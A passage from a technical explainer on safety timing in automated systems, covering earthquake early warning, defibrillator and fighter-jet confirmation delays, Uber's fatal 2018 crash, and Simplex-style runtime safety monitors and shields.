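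Suppose the vehicle needs an uncertainty of 1 in 100 million within 6 milliseconds. It runs the quick detector first. If the result is typical, the medium detector is guaranteed to reach the target, so the vehicle runs it next and finishes the check in 5 milliseconds. If the result is the worst possible, the vehicle runs the slow detector instead and reaches the target at exactly 6 milliseconds. The vehicle usually gets the faster answer and never misses the deadline.

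Multiplying the uncertainties is valid only if the detectors fail independently, which was far from true in the vehicle-detection data. A year later, Abdelzaher, Baruah, Burns and colleagues dropped the assumption. They ran every network on the same 1,800 samples and recorded the error rates of every possible combination. Their scheduler looks for the combination with the fewest false alarms among those that meet a time limit and a cap on missed hazards.

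In the worked example, the time limit was 50 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and the cap on missed hazards was 8.5%. A fixed set of networks that was sure to finish in time gave 4.6% false alarms. A three-network set gave 3.1% but could take 54 milliseconds, though the scheduler could still use it safely. If the first network finished within about 21 milliseconds, the second one started. Otherwise, the computer switched to two faster networks that were sure to finish in time. The switch doubled false alarms to 6.2%, but misses, at 7.0%, stayed under the cap.

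Across 1,000 trials with different limits, the false-alarm rate averaged 6.2% for fixed sets and 5.2% for the flexible schedule. A scheduler that knew every running time in advance would have averaged 4.8%, so the flexible schedule had little room for improvement.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the "worst-case" running times were only the 99th percentile of measured times. The researchers suggest stopping any network that overruns and treating its answer as "hazard". They also chose and scored the combinations on the same samples, so the error rates would probably be higher on new ones. The method is more convincing than these particular detectors, since a system that missed 8% of pedestrians would be unusable.

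### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake warnings put all of this into practice, with a deadline that differs for every recipient. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower, more destructive S-waves. A warning system detects the P-waves, estimates the earthquake's magnitude and alerts people before the S-waves arrive. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, calculate each person's warning as

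warning time = S-wave arrival − time to issue the alert − time to deliver it

A large earthquake can take tens of seconds to unfold, so its first seconds may look like those of a much smaller one. Waiting improves the estimate of its size but shortens the warning. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes this as the central difficulty for Google's system, which detects earthquakes through the motion sensors in Android phones. Underestimating an earthquake leaves people in danger without a warning, while overestimating it causes false alarms that erode trust.

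On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey, followed about nine hours later by one of magnitude 7.5. More than 55,000 people died. Google's researchers published their evaluation of the company's Android earthquake alert system in *Science* in July 2025. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never raised its estimate above 4.9. A magnitude 4.9 earthquake releases about 22,000 times less energy than a magnitude 7.8 one.

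Google's earthquake warning system has a loud "Take Action" alert that overrides a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, and a quieter "Be Aware" alert for light shaking. The first earthquake in Turkey struck at 4:17 in the morning, when only the loud alert would have woken most people. According to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent the loud alert to 469 phones and the quieter one to about half a million. It also underestimated the second earthquake, putting its magnitude at no more than 6.3, and sent 8,158 loud alerts.

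The software had stopped revising its estimate too soon because it followed an earthquake for only 10 seconds. Google has since extended this to 30 seconds. Noisy phones that triggered late also distorted the estimate, so the new version is more selective about which phones it uses. Google also stopped the quieter alert from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with their measurements of ground shaking.

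Google then ran the first earthquake through the revised software. Marcou and colleagues did the same with EPIC, an algorithm that California's warning system uses with conventional seismic stations, and compared it with another algorithm, FinDer:

| System | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Android, live in 2023 | 4.5 at 7.1 s | 4.9 at most |
| Android, revised and simulated | 4.6 at 6.3 s | 7.4 at 24 s |
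| EPIC, simulated | 5.6 at 4.6 s | 6.7 at 12.6 s |
| FinDer, simulated | 4.4 at 7 s | Above 6.7 from 18 s |

The revised Android software's first magnitude estimate was almost as wrong as the old software's. It did better because it kept updating the estimate, and it would have sent loud alerts to 10 million phones with up to 35 seconds of warning. The system can upgrade an alert, sending a mild one early and a stronger one as the estimate grows. But the later estimates do little for people near the epicentre. At the 3.5 km/s that Marcou and colleagues assume for S-waves, strong shaking has already spread about 84 km by the time the estimate reaches 7.4.

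Google revised the software after studying this earthquake, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how the software will perform in the next one. More encouragingly, Stogaitis reports that the typical error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) describes videos from two strong earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026 in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking starts, but people are more likely to post a video of an alert that worked. Physics World summarises a survey of 1.5 million recipients from 2023 and 2024, in which 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards.

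A lower alert threshold can make up for an underestimated magnitude. EPIC never estimated the first Turkish earthquake above magnitude 6.7, partly because it uses at most four seconds of data from each station. But if it had alerted everyone for whom it predicted at least light shaking, the city of Antakya would have had about 35 seconds of warning. With the threshold one step higher, at moderate shaking, Antakya would have received no alert, although the shaking there was violent. In the second earthquake, stations were sparser and the first alert took 10.4 seconds, so even with the lower threshold, about 30% of alerts to the worst-hit people would have come too late.

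Even perfect knowledge of the earthquake would leave a lot of uncertainty. Minson and colleagues simulated a system that knows the final magnitude and location immediately. Shaking at a given place still typically varies by a factor of two around the prediction, and no amount of waiting for a better magnitude removes that. They varied how likely damaging shaking had to be before the system sent an alert:

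| Required probability | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The 50% threshold misses most damaging earthquakes because small earthquakes are so common that the few with unusually strong shaking outnumber the large ones. For someone whose possible losses are 100 times the cost of taking cover, alerts at 50% would prevent 28% of the losses, net of the cost of responding. Alerts at 5% would prevent 80%, even though 79% of those alerts would be false.

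The same earthquake alert, at the same probability, can justify taking cover without justifying the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, so frequent false alerts are acceptable, at least until people start to ignore them. Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency reactor shutdown at more than $250 million, and they doubt that earthquake warnings are a good reason to trigger one.

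## Delaying automatic action on purpose

A confirmation delay is a period in which a system that has detected a possible danger deliberately waits for more evidence before acting. Defibrillators, Uber's test cars and the system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground have all used such delays. By the expected-cost rule, waiting seems to have been worthwhile in the defibrillators and the fighters. In 2018 one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian after its software had held back the brakes for one second of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

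### Defibrillators that give the heart time to recover

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and, if the lower chambers start beating dangerously fast, can interrupt the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. It sometimes also treats fast rhythms from the upper chambers, which are usually less dangerous. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the MADIT-RIT trial, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*, describes inappropriate shocks as common, with estimates from 8% to 40%.

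MADIT-RIT tested whether these devices should wait longer. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three programming schemes, with these delays before treatment:

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 s | Monitoring only | 60 s |
| 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

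The delayed scheme waits for a shorter time when the heart beats faster, because a very fast rhythm leaves less time before the patient collapses. The patients had weak hearts but no history of dangerous rhythms from the lower chambers. According to NEJM Clinician, the average follow-up was 1.4 years and a manufacturer of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) funded the trial.

In the results below, a hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the conventional group. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

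| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4%, ratio 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 5%, ratio 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2%, ratio 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 4.3%, ratio 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Both new schemes cut inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. Fainting, the most likely sign that treatment came too late, did not become more common. But only about 22 patients in each group fainted, so the trial could have failed to detect a modest increase.

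The effect on deaths is less certain. The high-rate scheme roughly halved the death rate, while the delayed scheme's reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). There were about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group, too few to show that one new scheme was better than the other. Still, the evidence of lives saved is stronger for the high-rate scheme, which mainly raised the threshold for treatment, than for the delayed scheme, which mainly added waiting.

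The delayed scheme changed more than the delay. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* describes delayed devices as checking the type of rhythm at 200 beats per minute and above, but mentions such a check for conventional devices only at 170–199. Some of the drop in inappropriate treatment may therefore come from better recognition of the rhythm.

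Waiting probably helped because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Even appropriate treatment, meaning treatment of rhythms that came from the lower chambers, fell from 22% of patients to 6% with the delayed scheme. Nearly all of that drop was in pacing. The share of patients who received an appropriate shock barely changed (4% and 3%), which suggests that rhythms needing a shock usually outlasted the delay.

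Inappropriate shocks did not fall significantly either (4% and 3%), while inappropriate pacing fell from 17% to 3%. If the new schemes do save lives, fewer mistaken shocks can't easily explain it. The first American College of Cardiology summary raises the possibility that pacing does harm, and calls the results hypothesis-generating. The second recommends that doctors adopt the new schemes as soon as possible. The case for adoption was already good in 2012, whether or not the delay saved lives, because patients avoided a lot of needless treatment with no visible harm.

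### Fighters that pull up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years to such accidents. Cockpit warnings did not solve the problem. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot is already about to pull up, and pilots learn to ignore it. A warning is also useless to a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) reports that such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for 28 seconds.

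The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands it back to the pilot. Its designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the lowest-ranked requirement for Auto GCAS, and higher requirements override it. The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or disrupt the mission. The requirements are ranked this way because pilots can switch the system off if it interferes, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off.

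To act as late as possible, the system has to know how much room a recovery would need. It repeats the following calculation throughout the flight:

1. From the aircraft's current state, predict the path it would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
2. Select the terrain ahead from a digital map. The area is usually fan-shaped, and it bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning.
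3. Divide that area into strips across the flight path and take the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. Lay the predicted recovery over this side view. If they touch, start the recovery.

The system therefore tests whether a recovery that starts now would still clear the ground. An aircraft can head straight at a mountain without triggering a recovery, as long as it still has room to pull up.

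Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s with its wings level, 400 metres above flat ground and 4 seconds from impact. A 5 g pull-up takes about 135 metres of height, and designers might add a 50-metre buffer. The automatic recovery system can then wait until the aircraft is at 185 metres, just over 2 seconds later. A warning that gives the pilot 2 seconds to react has to sound at 385 metres, almost immediately. A pilot who planned to pull out at 250 metres would hear that warning on every such dive but never trigger the automatic recovery.

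The designers measured how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots to accept it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The tests gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery can still clear the ground.

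Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Test pilots who had worked with the system are not typical users, but the finding fits the earlier experience with warnings.

Altunkaya and Özkol report that Auto GCAS saved eight pilots and seven aircraft between 2014, when it was introduced on the F-16, and 2019. A count of rescues is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and it doesn't show how a system that acted earlier would have performed. But Auto GCAS activates only after the point where a pilot would normally pull up, when the aircraft is very likely to be in real danger, which makes it more credible that these were real rescues.

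### Counting the crashes a safety system causes

A system that can take over an aircraft can also crash it. The risk ratio counts both effects:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

A ratio of 0.2 means that the system removes four-fifths of the risk. At 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 it does more harm than good. (One sentence by LeClair and colleagues puts the fraction the other way up, but their formula has the risk with the system on top.)

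Three kinds of collision can still happen with the system installed:

- **Outside the design:** the system was never meant to prevent the collision, for example because it stays off while the landing gear is down.
- **Unresolved:** the system tried to prevent the collision and failed.
- **Induced:** the aircraft was in no danger until the system acted.

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, there are 10 outside the design, 5 unresolved and 2 induced, so the risk ratio is 0.17. A system with the same 10 outside the design, but 1 unresolved and 6 induced, would have the same ratio but crash three times as many aircraft that were not in danger. Induced risk therefore needs its own limit. Acting later reduces the risk of induced collisions because the system has fewer occasions to act by mistake, but it increases the risk of unresolved ones because there is less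 room for an error in the system's map or predicted path.

In 2024 LeClair and colleagues proposed limits for light single-engine aircraft, adapted from the rules for systems that prevent mid-air collisions. These proposed limits are not official policy.

| Failure | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
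| Nuisance activation during continuous low flight over mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Unresolved collision risk | 1 in 1,000 |
| Induced collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Induced collision risk en route | 1 in 100,000 |

A nuisance activation occurs when the system works as designed but the situation did not call for it to act. Induced risk comes from erroneous activations, caused by faults such as a wrong entry in the terrain map. The limits for induced risk are 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for unresolved risk, because an aircraft that the system fails to save was already in danger.

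The limits on how often the system may itself create a collision risk are loose compared with the accident rate. Light aircraft and other private flying in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents, or about one per 400,000 hours. A system that just met the en-route limit would create a collision risk four times as often as that, so it would save lives overall only if pilots corrected more than three-quarters of these erroneous activations before they led to a crash. Near airports, where the limit is ten times looser, pilots would have to correct an even larger share. LeClair and colleagues require clear alerts and a way for the pilot to disconnect the system, but they expect erroneous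 activations to be harder to recognise in cloud.

### Too many activations in light aircraft

A light aircraft can't delay its recovery as long as a fighter can, relative to the danger, because it can't pull up as hard. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. At 2 g, recovering from the dive in the earlier example would take more than 500 metres instead of 135. Light aircraft fly much more slowly, which helps, but a gentle recovery still has to start earlier and is more likely to interrupt a pilot who has the situation under control. Newer systems reduce this problem by predicting several escape routes, such as a climbing turn to either side, and waiting until only one is left.

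Hook and colleagues tuned a version of NASA's software for the Cessna 172, a common training aircraft, and tested it by replaying the tracks of more than 8,000 real flights near Los Angeles. The software would have taken control needlessly at least once on 34% of the flights, mostly near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose.

The software already suppressed activations in zones around runways, which cut the number of activations in the March 2021 data from 3,482 to 1,819. That is still about two per flight hour, 20 times the loosest limit LeClair and colleagues proposed for nuisance activations, although they wrote those limits for flight away from airports. Many activations came from pilots practising landings, who set off the system at the same point on every circuit. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers had to estimate details such as bank angle from position reports,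 and errors in the recorded altitude caused some activations.

In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, the same software prevented 98.5% of collisions. Most recoveries cleared the ground by a comfortable margin, which suggests that the system could often have waited longer. But many of its failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains, where more delay would make things worse, so using one longer delay in every situation would be a poor fix. LeClair and colleagues had fewer nuisance activations when they flew another version of the software in a real aircraft, but 61 flight hours are far too few to demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000 hours.

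### Uber's one-second wait

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

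| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
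| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h and she died at the scene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact, and she braked 0.7 seconds after it.

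The software detected the woman early but did not predict her path correctly. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although its sensors had tracked her across the road for more than four seconds.

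Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable worry for experimental software. Other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though that count does not show how many followed needless braking.

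After the one-second delay, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the crash within the same two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. This combination almost ruled out emergency braking, and it made hard braking less likely in more serious emergencies. If avoiding a crash already requires a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², it will require even more a second later, unless the hazard has moved or the car has found a way around it.

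The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the wait increased the impact speed. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase and the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full allowed force. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

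The car lost more time before the one-second check than during it. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and to stop in time within its own braking limits, it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. That left about 3.5 seconds, enough for a one-second check, but the software didn't begin the check until almost a second after the car should have started braking.

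The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake might have saved her. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the brake's radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for handling commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

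The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing automatic action can be technically reasonable in experimental software. It criticised the decision to combine suppression with a ban on braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. It also found that Uber had done too little to compensate for known weaknesses in the software or to supervise its operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. But the software gave no alert when suppression began, even though the design relied on the operator to act during that second.

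Uber then removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that false hard braking did not increase. By then the test cars were driving at 40 km/h or less on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, it found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Recognizing the danger that early would have left time for a one-second check.

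### When a confirmation delay is justified

A delay has to fit into the time left once the system has recognised the danger. Uber's car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, so with a one-second wait it had to recognise the emergency at least 3.1 seconds before the impact. The software waited the full second however little time remained, and a fixed delay like this can't guarantee that enough time is left to act. The defibrillators in the delayed group waited 60, 12 or 2.5 seconds depending on the heart rate, and Auto GCAS recalculates the available room throughout the flight.

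The delay also has to allow time for something useful to happen. For example, a fast heart rhythm may stop on its own, or a pilot may pull up. Uber's car could gain little information from one more second because its software was discarding the information it had gathered in the previous four. If the designer is counting on a person to step in, the alert has to come at the start of the delay.

A system can often take a milder action while it checks. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² during the suppressed second would have slowed Uber's car by about 11 km/h, with little danger to anyone behind. But designers should test whether the milder action is harmless. In MADIT-RIT, most of the needless treatment was pacing, the gentler of the two options, and it may have contributed to deaths.

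If the danger remains after the delay, the system should normally act with full force, even if it is too late to prevent all of the harm. For example, a defibrillator treats an abnormal rhythm that persists, and Auto GCAS pulls up at 5 g.

Finally, the designer has to measure the harm from late actions as well as the drop in false ones. The MADIT-RIT trial recorded fainting and deaths alongside inappropriate treatment. If it had counted only inappropriate treatment, a device that never treated anyone would have had the best score.

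## Combining a fast safeguard with slower reasoning

Many systems pair a simple component that always finishes in time with a more capable one that takes longer to choose a good action. The simple component guards against the worst outcomes. If it can keep the system safe alone, then when the capable component is late, the system performs less well but stays safe. Uber had removed this kind of safeguard by switching off the Volvo's own emergency brake, so nothing could brake hard while Uber's software was still checking.

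### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- **Complex controller:** normally runs the machine. It can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.
- **Simple controller:** does little except keep the machine safe, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- **Monitor:** decides which controller's commands reach the machine.

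Auto GCAS has a similar structure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) identifies the system's preset roll and pull-up as the simple controller, and the pilot takes the place of the complex one.

The monitor only checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after a command is carried out. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is a good one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car driving at 50 km/h towards a wall five metres away has not hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable.

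In each cycle, the system works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst state that the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If that state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If it isn't, or if no command has arrived in time, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the recoverable region. Without that extra margin, control could flip back and forth.

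Suppose a car at 50 km/h is approaching a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.15 seconds. The car needs 15.9 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller when the obstacle is 17.7 metres away. If the car first detects the obstacle at 25 metres, the complex controller has about half a second to find something better than braking, such as a way around, and if it finds nothing, the simple controller can still stop the car in time.

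A weak simple controller takes away most of the benefit. If it braked at only 4 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 28 metres, leaving the complex controller no time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) makes the more general point that the switching rule has to be safe without being too cautious, and can only be as good as the designer's estimate of the recoverable region. Some designs use several fallback controllers to enlarge that region.

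The guarantee also holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection is lost if an operating-system fault crashes either one. Running them on separate hardware reduces this risk.

### Safety shields and old observations

A safety shield corrects individual commands, so the complex controller stays in charge. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, describe how to build one:

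1. Model the situation as a game in which the environment can move other cars and pedestrians in any way the model allows.
2. Mark the unsafe states, then find the actions in every other state that avoid them indefinitely, whatever the environment does.
3. While the machine is running, look up the current state. Pass the proposed command if it is on the list of safe actions, and otherwise replace it with one that is.

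Engineers do the first two steps in advance, which leaves little to compute on the road.

A shield of this kind intervenes as late as it safely can, so it leaves no margin for outdated sensor data. Suppose the data in the braking example is half a second old. When the reported distance is 17.7 metres, the true distance is 10.8 metres, so the car brakes as designed but hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. The collision happens even though the shield's logic is correct and its calculation may take only a few milliseconds, because the calculation uses the car's state from half a second earlier.

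When observations are delayed, correcting for the car's own movement is enough for a stationary obstacle but not for a pedestrian, who may have moved too. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' shields record the commands issued since the last observation, work out every state the car could be in now, and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. In their model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction every half-second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds the shield must allow for a pedestrian up to 3 metres from the reported position.

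The researchers built shields for delays of up to 1.5 seconds and attached them to a deliberately reckless driving program in the CARLA simulator. The car avoided every collision at an intersection and never broke the safety rule near pedestrians. Longer delays caused unnecessary braking. The shields braked earlier and switched on and off more often, because the worst case they were designed for usually didn't happen.

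This protection depends on knowing the longest possible delay. The model also used coarse, half-second steps, and rounding errors sometimes left the shield's list of safe actions empty. Preparing the shield for a single pedestrian scene took 0.8 seconds with no delay in the model and 119 seconds with the longest delay, so covering a whole city this way would be difficult.

A safety filter is a gentler variant that changes each command as little as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes filters that limit how quickly a machine may approach an unsafe state. In a simple version, the filter chooses the command u closest to the requested command r that satisfies

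db/dt ≥ −kb

where b is the safety margin and k sets how fast the margin may shrink. For a car, b could be the distance that would be left over after full braking. With k at 1 per second and full braking at 7 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h with 10 metres to spare has to brake at about 2 m/s². With 4 metres to spare it has to brake at 5 m/s², and with nothing to spare at the full 7. The survey warns that excessive perception latency can invalidate a filter's guarantee too.

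### A 14-millisecond shield beside a 590-millisecond planner

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) combined a shield with a much slower neural network. One program proposes up to 16 movements for a robot. The network, called a world model, predicts the results of each over the next two seconds and ranks them by likely progress and risk. The shield then rejects any movement that fails one of eight fixed checks. One check is whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards, which is the recoverability test from Simplex.

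They measured these latencies on a robot's own computer, and with a nearby server running the world model:

| Step | Robot only | With server |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision, median | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| Full decision, 99th percentile | 870 ms | 310 ms |
| Shield | 14 ms | 14 ms |

The robot never waits for a ranking. It uses the latest one available, and if that is too old, it continues with only the proposals and the shield. The limit was 300 milliseconds with the server. Zhong and colleagues report that 0.4% of decisions exceeded this limit, which seems inconsistent with a 99th percentile of 310 milliseconds.

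The safety claim therefore depends on the 14 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 2 centimetres in that time, and 89 centimetres in 590 milliseconds. But the 14 milliseconds includes only the shield's computing time, and Zhong and colleagues give no percentile for it. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter that kept a remotely operated robot away from the wrong switch took under 6 milliseconds on average but up to 22. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting a shield's maximum latency and the sensors it depends on.

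Sensing and stopping can take far longer than the shield. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds up the delays for a robot that stops when someone crosses a light curtain:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Safety controller's input | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link | 30–39 ms |

The robot receives the signal after 60 to 100 milliseconds and then still has to come to rest. The wireless link also has a time limit of up to 192 milliseconds, after which a missing message triggers a stop. The distance between people and the robot has to allow for that limit, not just for the usual delay.

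Zhong and colleagues also ran 600 simulated episodes of each of several designs:

| Design | Task success | Collisions | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the slower ranking component fixed that and raised task success by 7 percentage points, without ever making the robot wait.

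The last row of the table weakens the claim that safety comes only from the shield. With the same shield, the collision rate was 7% when movements were chosen at random and 3% when they were chosen by ranking, a difference too large to be chance. A bad ranking can't switch off the shield's checks, but the checks miss some hazards. Zhong and colleagues mention transparent obstacles and people who step into the robot's path after the check. A good ranking probably keeps the robot away from some of these situations. The study measured collisions in simulation and latency on real hardware, so it does not show that the shield can stop a real robot in time.

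### A fallback that raised another risk

A simple controller helps only if it is safer than the controller it replaces. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained a neural network to drive in a highway simulator without delay, then delayed its actions. A delay of 0.1 seconds hardly affected lane-keeping, but the probability of leaving the lane rose to 3% at 0.15 seconds, 23% at 0.2 and 54% at 0.3. Weng and Yun found a jump in the same range in CARLA.

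The researchers then added a switch. If the network's input had not arrived within 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, one of two rule-based controllers took over. An optimiser chose how often to use each setting. With random delays, the results were:

| Average delay | Leaving the lane | Short time to collision | Short following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.6% → 4.1% | 10% → 10.4% | 50% → 41% |
| 0.2 s | 11.5% → 17.2% | 10% → 4.0% | 50% → 22% |
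| 0.3 s | 28.5% → 35.7% | 10% → 1.3% | 50% → 14% |

(Each arrow runs from the network alone to the network with the switch. "Short" means below a threshold that the network alone fell under 10% or 50% of the time at that delay.)

At an average delay of 0.3 seconds, the switch nearly eliminated short times to collision but increased lane departures by a quarter. At 0.1 seconds, it made lane departures more than six times as common and did not improve the time to collision. The researchers had listed lane departures among the dangers the fallback was supposed to prevent. They say departures increased because the rule-based controllers considered only the gap and the time to collision.

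It is unclear whether the switch made driving safer overall, because the comparison does not include crashes and the threshold for a "short" time to collision was between 12 and 18 seconds, which is far from an emergency. At the shortest delay, though, the fallback looks like a mistake. Designers should test a fallback against every hazard the system faces, including those unrelated to the reason for switching.

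### Quick controllers and slow reasoning models in cars

Some driving systems now use large language models, or similar models that also take in images, to interpret situations that ordinary driving software handles badly. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street, where a reasoning model can infer that a child may be following even though no sensor has detected one. Such a model can also work out that a police officer's signal to stop overrides a green light.

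Reasoning models are often too slow to control the brakes directly, especially if the car has to reach them over a network. A common solution is to pair them with a fast controller. The controller steers and brakes using the latest sensor data, while the reasoning model works in the background and sends broader guidance, such as a lower speed or a different lane. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the controller brakes without waiting for the model.

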